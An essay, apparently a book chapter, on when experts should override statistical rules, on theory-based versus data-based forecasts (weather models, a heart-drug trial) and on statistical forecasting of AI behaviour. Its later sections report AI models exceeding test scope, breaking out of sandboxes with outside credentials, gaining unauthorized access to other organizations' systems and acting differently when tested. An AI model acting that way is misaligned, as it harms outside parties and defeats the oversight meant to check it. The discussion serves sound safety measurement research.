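The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout call departing from a successful rule "defecting", and argue that people should resist the temptation to do it. They think we should judge a strategy by its overall results, not by whether each departure seems reasonable at the time.

Experts who were free to override a rule when they saw good reason to, such as Leli and Filskov's clinicians, did worse than the rule, even though this approach seems to keep the rule's successes and correct some of its failures. The clinicians presumably thought their reasons were good, and they were wrong too often, so it doesn't help to tell experts to override a rule only when their reasons seem good.

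This is a strong argument against an expert with no record of successful overrides. Grove and Meehl make a similar point about clinicians who believe the research doesn't apply to them. If only one or two clinicians in 100 beat the formula, a clinician who claims to be one of them needs evidence. The odds are a little better in the bail study, but a judge who knows nothing about their own results should still expect to do worse than the algorithm.

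Bishop and Trout's conclusion depends on counting a very broad class of past overrides, so their argument is weaker against narrower strategies. "Override when you have good reason" has a poor record, but "lower the sales forecast when you know that a large customer is leaving" may have a very good one. Results can differ greatly between types of override, as in the sales figures, where downward adjustments did much better than upward ones.

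The argument also assumes that the rule still works as it did in the cases that make up its record. In Allegheny County, the algorithm was no longer receiving the right data, so following the displayed score would not have been the same strategy that had succeeded before. An expert who checks the data can discover this without being better than the algorithm at predicting what will happen to a child.

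### Setting a high threshold

The sales data support Grove and Meehl's advice to override only for very clear reasons, since planners would have lost little by giving up their small adjustments. But a high threshold helps only if experts can tell their strong reasons from weak ones. In the bail study, high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so limiting the number of overrides would not by itself have separated good overrides from bad ones.

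Robyn Dawes tested a very strict threshold in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. He told the other members of the committee that they would see only applicants whose grades and test scores were above a cutoff. He then secretly included applicants below the cutoff who seemed to have some special strength. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of them highly enough to have any chance of admission. For each of these applicants, another applicant above the cutoff had a comparable strength.

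The experiment measured the committee's opinions, not how the applicants would have done as students. It still shows why an unusual fact can seem more important than it is. Someone looking at a single rejected applicant sees a special strength, but has to look at the whole pile to see that many of the accepted applicants have one too.

### Recording and scoring overrides

Fildes and Goodwin advise planners to write down the reason whenever they adjust a forecast. A written record may discourage needless changes, and it lets a company find out later which kinds of reasons were good. In their survey of forecasters, 69 percent said their companies recorded reasons, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

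Experts can also override a rule without recording it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the American pretrial system, most of them in Virginia. Officers there calculate a defendant's risk score and can override the recommendation it produces if they give the court a written justification. But many told Riley that they also influenced the result informally, for example by how they scored a risk factor. One factor is whether the defendant has a job of at least 20 hours a week, and an officer has to decide whether irregular work counts. An officer who stretches the definition to help a defendant has in effect overridden the rule, but the records show only a lower score. This makes the rule harder to evaluate, because errors that appear to be the rule's may come from how the officer scored the defendant.

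The scoring would be more informative if planners recorded their confidence in each adjustment. If a planner gives each of 50 adjustments a 90 percent chance of improving the forecast and only 30 do, the company learns that adjustments the planner is 90 percent sure of improve it only about 60 percent of the time. The planner may still be useful if those adjustments improve the forecast more often than those made with 60 percent confidence.

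Overrides are easier to score in some tasks than in others. A company can soon check whether a sales planner's adjusted forecast was closer to actual sales than the original. When a judge jails someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody ever finds out whether that was necessary. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how judges did as a group only because defendants came before them more or less at random. Each judge had about 600 cases on average, including about 110 overrides, which was still generally too few to tell how good a particular judge was.

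### Making the expert's judgment part of the rule

Dawes and colleagues prefer to put the expert's knowledge into the rule. If clinicians think the rule is missing something important, an analyst can add it as another variable, even if it is only an overall impression of the patient. The analyst can then use the data to determine how much weight to give it.

Suppose a rule gives each of 1,000 hospital patients a 10 percent risk of falling, and a nurse ticks a box for the 100 who seem at higher risk. If 25 of those 100 fall and 75 of the other 900 do, the hospital can use 25 percent for similar patients whose box is ticked and about 8 percent for the rest. If only 10 of the 100 had fallen, the tick would have added no information, and the hospital would leave it out of the rule. Either way, the nurse contributes an observation but doesn't make the final prediction.

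An expert's advantage over a rule can lead to a better rule. Dawes and colleagues cite a business study by Blattberg and Hoch in which managers had inside information that the statistical models lacked. Blattberg and Hoch recommended weighting the model and the manager equally. Dawes and colleagues also describe a 1989 study in which a specialist who had examined intensive care patients predicted their outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. Its successor, APACHE-III, later predicted which patients would survive to leave the hospital better than doctors did.

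A single box doesn't separate an expert's strong reasons from weak ones. Perhaps the nurse had seen something as clear as a broken leg in 10 of the 100 patients, of whom 9 fell, and had only a vague worry about the other 90, of whom 16 fell. The rule would give everyone with a tick a risk of 25 percent, which is much too low for the first group, whose rate was 90 percent, and somewhat too high for the second, whose rate was 18 percent. If the nurse also recorded how sure they were, the rule could treat the two groups differently.

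The hospital can set these weights only after it has seen how earlier warnings turned out. When a nurse first notices that a new medicine makes patients unsteady, the hospital has no earlier warnings about that medicine to count, so it has to decide how far to trust the nurse's explanation of why those patients will fall.

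## When does knowledge of causes predict better than past frequencies?

Knowledge of causes can predict better than past frequencies when a situation has no close precedent, provided that the theory is well tested and the forecaster can measure the inputs it requires. Even defenders of statistical rules accept this exception. But a good theory doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Physicists understand the causes of weather well, yet models trained on past weather now usually beat models built on the laws of physics.

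### The atomic bomb

Meehl's example of a forecast without past cases was the first atomic bomb. Nobody had set one off before July 1945, so a forecaster who relied on frequencies would have had to use the record of ordinary explosives, which release energy by rearranging atoms into new molecules. The forecaster could not have predicted from any record of chemical reactions that a few kilograms of metal could destroy a city.

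Physicists expected an enormous explosion because they understood a different process, nuclear fission. Splitting a uranium nucleus with a neutron releases tens of millions of times as much energy as burning a carbon atom. It also releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each split causes two more, the number of splits doubles with every generation, and the 80th generation alone splits about 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

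This is theory-mediated prediction, which means forecasting from an account of what causes the outcome instead of from how often similar outcomes have occurred. The physicists still used frequencies. They had measured how many neutrons a split releases on average and how often a neutron splits a nucleus it hits. But these tiny events had happened many times in laboratories, and the physicists used the theory to predict how they would combine in a device that nobody had tried.

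### Three conditions

In a 1989 article in the journal *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl gave three conditions for successful theory-mediated prediction:

- The forecaster has access to the major causes of the outcome.
- The forecaster can measure the state of the system accurately.
- The forecaster has a well-corroborated theory, one that has passed demanding tests, to get from the causes and measurements to a forecast.

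Astronomers can forecast eclipses accurately because the gravity of a few bodies accounts for nearly all of the motion, telescopes measure the bodies' positions precisely, and the theory has survived centuries of tests. Forecasts about other objects in the solar system can be much worse, even though the theory of gravity is the same. If astronomers have seen a new asteroid for only a few nights, they can't measure its orbit well enough to say where it will be in 50 years. A comet can drift off its predicted path because jets of gas push it, and astronomers may not know how strong the jets will be.

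Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that psychology met none of the conditions. For example, whether a parolee offends again depends partly on whom he meets and whether he finds work after his release, and no psychologist can observe these things beforehand. Interviews and questionnaires measure his character only roughly. Psychologists also disagree about which theory of personality is right, and none yields a definite forecast for one man.

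Medicine comes closer, because doctors can measure many of the causes of illness and often know how they work. But as the intensive care studies showed, doctors don't always predict better than a scoring system.

The three conditions make an accurate forecast from theory possible, but a forecast from past cases may still be more accurate if the statistical method has many good cases to learn from. Weather forecasting is a good place to compare the two.

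### Ordinary weather

The leading physics-based forecast is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, based on observations. It then uses the equations of atmospheric motion to calculate the state a short time later, and repeats this step until it reaches the day being forecast.

Machine-learned models such as Google's GraphCast don't use these equations. Developers train them on decades of past weather, adjusting each model until its predictions match what happened next. The resulting predictions are actuarial. HRES also predicts mechanically, but from theory, so comparing the two kinds of model tests theory against past cases without human judgment on either side.

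In ordinary conditions, the learned models are usually more accurate. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast beat HRES on 90 percent of 1,380 measures of accuracy. GenCast, a later model that gives a range of possible forecasts, beat the European Centre's equivalent on 97.2 percent of 1,320 measures.

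These results are compatible with the physics being correct. No computer can follow every gust and cloud, so physics-based models divide the atmosphere into boxes and approximate what happens inside each one. The approximations introduce errors that tend to recur, and a model trained on observed weather doesn't necessarily repeat them.

### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather should be harder for a learned model to predict, because it lies outside the range of past cases at that place. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared HRES with the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi.

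The researchers divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into small grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of the models' training data. They then looked for weather in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate events is much smaller, since one heatwave can break records in many neighboring cells.

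The learned models were generally more accurate than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (the interval between making a forecast and the weather it describes). The learned models predicted too few records, and they underestimated heat records by more when those records exceeded the old ones by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in their training data. They argue that HRES has no such cap because physical principles let it extrapolate.

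### How scoring changes the ranking

Several later papers dispute this conclusion, mainly because of how Zhang and colleagues scored the forecasts. The learned models in their study each gave a single figure and were trained to minimize average squared error. The best figure by that standard is the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose the record is 40 degrees and, on ten days with the same outlook, the temperature reaches 37 on eight days and 42 on two. A perfect forecast of the average is 38 every time. If a researcher scores only the two record days, this forecast is 4 degrees too low. A forecast of 42 for all ten days would look perfect on the record days but be a false alarm on the other eight. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather instead of an average, so it predicts extremes more often.

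Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and tried other tests. In one, they compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. But Zhang also co-wrote a follow-up, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), that was less favorable to HRES. It tested four models on the weather of 2022 and judged them all against the same estimate of what had happened. The table converts the models' error rates into the number of forecasts for every 100 heat records that occurred.

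| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES predicted about twice as many of the records as Aurora, but gave nine times as many false alarms. As with the nurse's precautions, the better choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. HRES gave 26 more correct warnings and 88 more false alarms, so it is the better model if missing a record is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

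A user could also change how readily a model triggers a warning, for instance by warning whenever Aurora's forecast comes within a degree of the record. How well this works depends on how much information the forecasts contain about future records. Biegert and colleagues found roughly the same amount in all four models' forecasts, with slightly less in Pangu-Weather's. An earlier analysis, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), found that GraphCast and Fuxi were more informative than HRES in most settings, including at thresholds for records.

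### Forecasts that give probabilities

The fairest comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. If 10 of 50 forecasts in an ensemble exceed the record, the forecast chance of a new record is 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because developers train them on the same history.

That expectation was wrong for heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. The learned ensembles' Brier scores for record heat three days ahead were 21 and 24 percent better. Between 39 and 45 percent of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with between 9 and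 21 percent for the learned ensembles.

The size of this lead depends on what counts as the true temperature. When Wessel and colleagues used readings from 5,778 weather stations, about half of the records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62 or 63 percent for the physics-based one. With a different reconstruction of the weather, the physics-based ensemble did better on some measures. The study covers only one year and does not examine wind or rain.

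In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four learned ensembles further beyond the old records, raising the threshold in steps up to two standard deviations above the local record. The standard deviation here measures how much a place's monthly extremes vary from year to year. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record and 55 to 62 percent better at the highest threshold.

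Most of the improvement came from days when no such heat occurred, so it is weaker evidence that learned models can extrapolate than it appears. The physics-based ensemble overestimated the probability of exceeding the highest threshold by a factor of about eight, which worsened its score. Only 28 cases exceeded that threshold, and they may have come from just a few heatwaves. In those cases, the error of WeatherNext 2, one of the learned ensembles, was 18 percent larger than that of the physics-based ensemble.

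Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the original comparison for 2020 and found that the ranking on temperature records could reverse when they changed the dataset used as the truth. But the physics-based model, HRES, was closer to the strength of record winds with every dataset. There is therefore good evidence that physics-based forecasts were better at predicting that strength, but the claim that they are better for record-breaking weather in general no longer holds.

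### Records and real novelty

In 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the most extreme case in the training data for that region, yet GraphCast, a model trained on weather from the whole world, forecast it up to eight days ahead. Researchers whose work Messori and colleagues review think it could do this because the training data included similar storms in other regions.

Removing a kind of event from the training data is a better test of how a model handles novel events. When researchers trained FourCastNet, another learned model, without strong tropical cyclones, it predicted Category 5 storms poorly. A physics-based model doesn't need examples of such storms, although its approximations may be less accurate in extreme conditions.

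A learned model can also get part of an unusual event right by relying on what usually happens. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the US plains, and the temperature fell by more than 34 degrees Celsius in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's timing better than the physics-based models in use, which had it moving too slowly. But the learned models did not show how sharp the change would be. Researchers suspect that the learned models got the timing right because most past fronts had moved at about that speed. If so, they would have mistimed an unusually slow front.

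Forecasters can combine the two methods. Messori and colleagues found that some of the largest and most consistent improvements came from doing so, often by using a statistical method to correct a physics-based forecast. Wessel and colleagues tried a simple version, using the physics-based ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019 to adjust its forecasts for 2022. The share of heat records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble fell from around 40 percent to between 9 and 16 percent, about the same as for the learned ensembles.

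### A treatment that should have worked

Medicine offers a clearer warning about theories that have not passed the right test. After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These people are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors often treated them with drugs that control the heart's rhythm (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). If the extra beats could set off a fatal disturbance, suppressing them should save lives. But nobody knew whether it did, as the *Preliminary report* (1989) on the drugs acknowledged.

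The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the idea under favorable conditions, because it included only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress. Researchers randomly assigned 755 of them to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5 percent) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on the placebo.

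The doctors correctly predicted that the drugs would suppress the extra beats, but they were wrong to expect that this would prevent deaths. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, rhythm disturbances were about as common in both groups but more often fatal in patients on the drugs. Researchers then tested a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that trial early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't take it.

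Of the three conditions, doctors came closest to meeting the measurement condition, since they could count extra beats accurately. But they didn't have access to all the major causes, because their explanation left out other effects of the drugs on the heart. The extra beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case removing them would have done little good. The theory was also not well corroborated, because the evidence came from watching patients rather than comparing similar patients with and without the drugs.

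Past frequencies alone would not have prevented the mistake. Patients with more extra beats did die more often, and an analyst using a formula based on that fact might have lowered a patient's predicted risk once a drug had suppressed the beats. The analyst would have been as wrong as the doctors. A frequency observed in untreated patients can stop holding when somebody intervenes. Only a comparison of outcomes between patients who took the drugs and similar patients who did not showed that the treatment was dangerous.

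Even the trial's figures apply most directly to patients like those who took part, all of whom had recently had a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the trial's result to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. Doctors treating someone with a different heart condition face the reference-class problem again, and need some understanding of how the drugs cause harm to judge whether the result applies.

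### Three meanings of "mechanistic"

People call at least three ways of making a forecast "mechanistic", and the evidence comparing experts' predictions with those of rules has very different implications for each.

A formal causal model, such as HRES, calculates its forecast from equations. This is mechanical prediction, even though it isn't actuarial, so the fact that formulas have predicted better than clinicians is no evidence against it. But we can learn how accurate a causal model is only by comparing its forecasts with outcomes.

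In other cases, a person applies a well-tested law without a full model. A plumber who knows that water expands when it freezes can predict that a sealed, full pipe will burst in the first hard frost, even in a house where no pipe has ever burst. The plumber still has to judge whether the law applies, and the forecast will be wrong if the pipe contains antifreeze. But most plumbers with the same facts would make the same forecast. Professor Glotz's broken leg is a case of this kind, and the four features that Meehl listed help explain why overriding the actuarial rule is safe.

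An expert's causal story leaves much more to judgment. A psychologist who expects a patient to quit treatment because of a problem with "mother-figures" has to choose which causes matter, guess how strong they are and combine them informally. In the comparative studies, formulas predicted better than very similar judgments. The doctors' account of extra heartbeats was much better than most such stories because they could measure the supposed cause and change it, but it still led them to the wrong prediction about who would live.

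The label "mechanistic" is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a forecast. An engineer who predicts what an AI model will do from knowledge of its training might be using any of these methods, and a story told confidently can sound like a law. It helps to ask whether someone else could reach the same forecast by following the engineer's written steps, and whether the theory has predicted results in situations that weren't used to develop it.

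A causal explanation can also be tested before the outcome occurs. Suppose a nurse thinks that a new medicine will make patients fall because it lowers their blood pressure when they stand up. The hospital can check the next ten patients who take it, without waiting for anyone to fall. If their blood pressure doesn't drop when they stand, the explanation is probably wrong. If it does drop, the hospital has a good reason to take precautions, but it should still count the falls. The heart drugs also had the effect doctors expected, but researchers found that they increased deaths.

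## How well do statistical forecasts of AI behavior work?

Statistical forecasts of AI behavior can be fairly good when they concern the same model and more cases of the kind already tested. They are much less reliable when the model changes or people use it in a new way. Four things can serve as the actuarial table: failure rates in tests, extrapolation from common to rare behavior, programs trained to predict a model's answers, and trends in what models can do. Researchers have scored human experts mainly on their forecasts of these trends, so AI has no equivalent of the 136 comparisons between human and statistical prediction that Grove and Meehl collected.

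### Failure rates in tests

Suppose a developer runs a model on 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 in 1,000, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than that. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the same limit.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 still means 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower the upper limit on that rate to 1 in 10 million, a developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

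The limit also depends on the trials being independent. If the 3,000 trials are 100 scenarios run 30 times each, and the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, the developer has learned about only 100 cases, and the limit is about 3 percent.

The trials must also come from the same distribution as the real uses, so each kind of case must be as common in the tests as in practice. Suppose 1 percent of real uses are of a kind that the tests leave out, and the model fails in a tenth of them. That produces 10,000 failures in 10 million uses, and the developer would see none of them no matter how many times it ran the original tests. A model that recognizes tests may also break this condition by behaving differently in them.

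### How rates vary with the model and the setting

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. That is 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate for this test could easily be anywhere from 10 to 36 percent.

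Anthropic has also tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from everything else. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a rate of 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. A forecast based on the older model's rate would have predicted about 13 times as many violations as occurred. The rate fell this time, but a forecaster could not have known from the first figure whether it would rise or fall.

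Rates in ordinary use can be far lower. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found one class of problem actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's responses. These figures cover different actions, so they are not directly comparable, but a forecaster still needs a reason to think two settings are alike before applying a rate from one to the other. Even a single model can have more than one rate. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so people may get different behavior from them.

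An estimated failure rate can depend more on which cases are counted than on the number of failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 test records in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one incident in 47,000 records. After finding a fourth, it searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the four incidents amount to about one in 120 million records.

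Both figures are correct, but all four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built and that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. Even one in 47,000 is probably too low a forecast for the next such test, because many of the 141,000 records may have come from tests without that partner's mistake.

Companies don't usually turn these rates into a risk rating by formula. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the safety report that Anthropic published with the models, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes the process as collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes". In Meehl's terms, the rating is a clinical judgment based on actuarial data. Mowshowitz thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, and he tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from the model's own misbehavior is low.

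### Extrapolating to rare behavior

A developer who can't run 30 million trials may be able to learn more from each one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by estimating each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. A model might refuse two requests for a poison recipe when each is tried once, but comply with one of them once in 100 tries and with the other once in a billion.

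Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and these get higher as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues found that they grow in a fairly regular way. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 percent have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1 percent at least 1 in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so making the group ten times more select has shrunk the exponent by a third. If the pattern continues, the forecasts are:

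| Most effective queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The method scores each query as −log(−log p), where p is the query's elicitation probability. It plots the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fits a straight line to these points, and extends the line to make the forecast. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, and is correct only if the scores have a certain kind of distribution.

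The total risk can be high even if each query is unlikely to elicit harmful behavior. If 10,000 people each send a query that works once in 10,000 tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of up to 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts against much larger samples. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a job such as sales or medical advice, and tested whether any led the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

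The table shows how far off the forecasts typically were. An error of 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The comparison method assumes the scores follow a bell curve and fits that curve to all of them, instead of only the ten highest.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, new method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the most dangerous query | 50 times | 250 times |
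| Share of queries that often work | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful response (from 1,000 queries) | 20 times | 300 times |
| Share of system prompts that lead to misaligned answers | 11 times | 13,000 times |

The comparison method did so badly because most queries are harmless, and a curve fitted to typical queries can be very wrong about the worst ones. It also underestimated the risk of the worst query, which is the more dangerous error, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

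The average error was a factor of 50, but 72 percent of the new method's forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. A developer could use forecasts like these to learn that a risk is closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in a billion, but not to promise that a failure will happen less than once a year.

Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, or a key word in it. This takes little compute but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. That is encouraging, but the experiment left out substances for which the early queries already worked more than half the time.

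Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, while the public can send a popular model billions of queries a day. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. Real attackers change their queries when they learn what works, and other people find new uses for a model as it improves. The method greatly reduces the need for huge numbers of trials, but it still requires new cases to resemble the old ones.

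### Training a program to predict a model's answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they often leave out things that influenced the answer, so a person who reads the reasoning may misjudge what the model will do next. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, instead trained a second model to forecast behavior from the reasoning, whether or not a reader could follow it.

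The researchers had this forecaster predict how often a model would give the same answer if asked the same question again, and how much the answer would change if someone removed part of the question. To measure what actually happened, they ran the model ten times on each question and ten times on each altered version. They compared the forecaster with two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning and made their own predictions.

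These results are for Qwen3.5-2B, one of the two small models whose answers the forecasters predicted. Each figure is the correlation between a forecaster's ranking of the cases and the true ranking.

| Forecaster | Same answer again | Effect of removing part of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | .74 | .65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .27 | .52 |
| GPT-5.4 | .22 | .42 |

The trained forecaster easily outperformed Opus and GPT, using less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This closely resembles the older studies, with Opus and GPT as the experts reading a file. But the forecaster had learned from many cases with known results, while Opus and GPT had no feedback on how this model behaves, like a psychologist who never hears what happened to a client. It is unclear how much practice would have narrowed the gap, or how human experts would have done.

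A related task was to predict whether a hint in the question had changed the answer. Opus scored .77, and a forecaster trained directly on this task scored .73. A forecaster first trained to predict the effect of removing part of a question scored highest, at .80.

The forecaster's accuracy fell when the questions changed. Levy and colleagues used three sets of questions, on mathematics, logic and factual claims from Wikipedia. When they trained a forecaster on two sets and tested it on the third, its correlation for repeated answers was .24 on the factual claims, .12 on the mathematics and almost zero on the logic. Brief further training on the new set raised the correlations to .54, .19 and .44. Like Rubin's law schools, the forecaster could adapt once it had results from the new population.

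Forecasts of the effect of removing part of a question did better, with correlations of .37 to .65 before any further training. The written reasoning may have mattered little for these forecasts. In another experiment, leaving out the reasoning lowered the forecaster's correlation only from .72 to .71, compared with a drop from .57 to .32 for repeated answers.

Levy and colleagues say they have not established how well the method works on substantially different tasks. They studied small models answering short-answer questions. Predicting whether an answer will repeat is very different from predicting whether an AI agent will break into a computer. The method also needs many examples of whatever it predicts, and nobody has thousands of examples of a model's rarest and most harmful actions.

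### Trends in capability

Other forecasts are about what future models will be able to do. The best-known trend comes from METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models. METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

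A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do a task that the model has about an even chance of completing. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. By April 2026 the record was about 12 hours, held by Claude Opus 4.6, according to *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026). Opus 4.6 usually took much less time than a person would on such tasks, so the figure does not mean that it could work alone for 12 hours.

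The estimates are very imprecise. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The later estimate for Opus 4.6, 12 hours, is inside that interval, so some of the apparent jump between the two models may come from the choice of tasks.

Different methods can also give very different forecasts for the same model. Before METR tested Claude Mythos, Donahue predicted a time horizon of 16 hours, based on how earlier models' time horizons related to their scores on other tests. Another analyst's formula, which used only the score on one coding test, gave 34 hours. That analyst distrusted the result because Mythos had scored 94 percent, and nobody knew how close this was to the highest score the test allowed. Donahue's formula fitted 14 recent models almost perfectly, but Donahue had built it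 from those same models, so the close fit is no substitute for cross-validation.

Forecasters disagree about which curve to extend. The time horizon depends on how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If that slope keeps flattening until it reaches zero, long tasks are no harder for the model than short ones, and the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. By contrast, a horizon that keeps doubling at a steady pace always stays finite. Both forecasts use the same data and diverge only beyond its range. In a discussion of this idea, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant prefers to extend the horizon because the slope is so noisy. The trend in the slope was statistically significant for OpenAI's models, but not for all companies' models together until Opus 4.5 came out.

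### Trends compared with expert forecasts

Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a large tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. An AI system did so in July 2025. On MATH, a test of competition problems, the best score fell in a range to which the superforecasters had given a 9.3 percent chance and the experts 21.4 percent.

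The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned similar forecasts in 2021. Professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach about 13 percent within a year, but it reached 50 percent. They erred in the other direction on image recognition, expecting too much progress in making it resistant to deliberately altered pictures. More recently, gentic.news reported that Claude Mythos had overtaken superforecasters' year-end prediction for time horizons.

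Extending a trend has not clearly worked better. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached a little over two and a half hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was more than four times as long. A forecaster who started from Opus 4.5 would have done better, predicting about six hours. In an informal online poll shortly before the result, the average guess was 7.9 hours. The poll was closer, but the measurements are so uncertain that this is only weak evidence in favor of judgment.

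These examples also aren't fair comparisons. The people in the tournament and the poll knew about past trends and probably used them. Testing whether their judgment improved on those trends would require scoring them against a fixed formula on many questions. AI tournaments produce few independent results, because one unexpected advance can raise AI scores on several tests at once, so ten forecasts that were all too low may reflect a single mistake.

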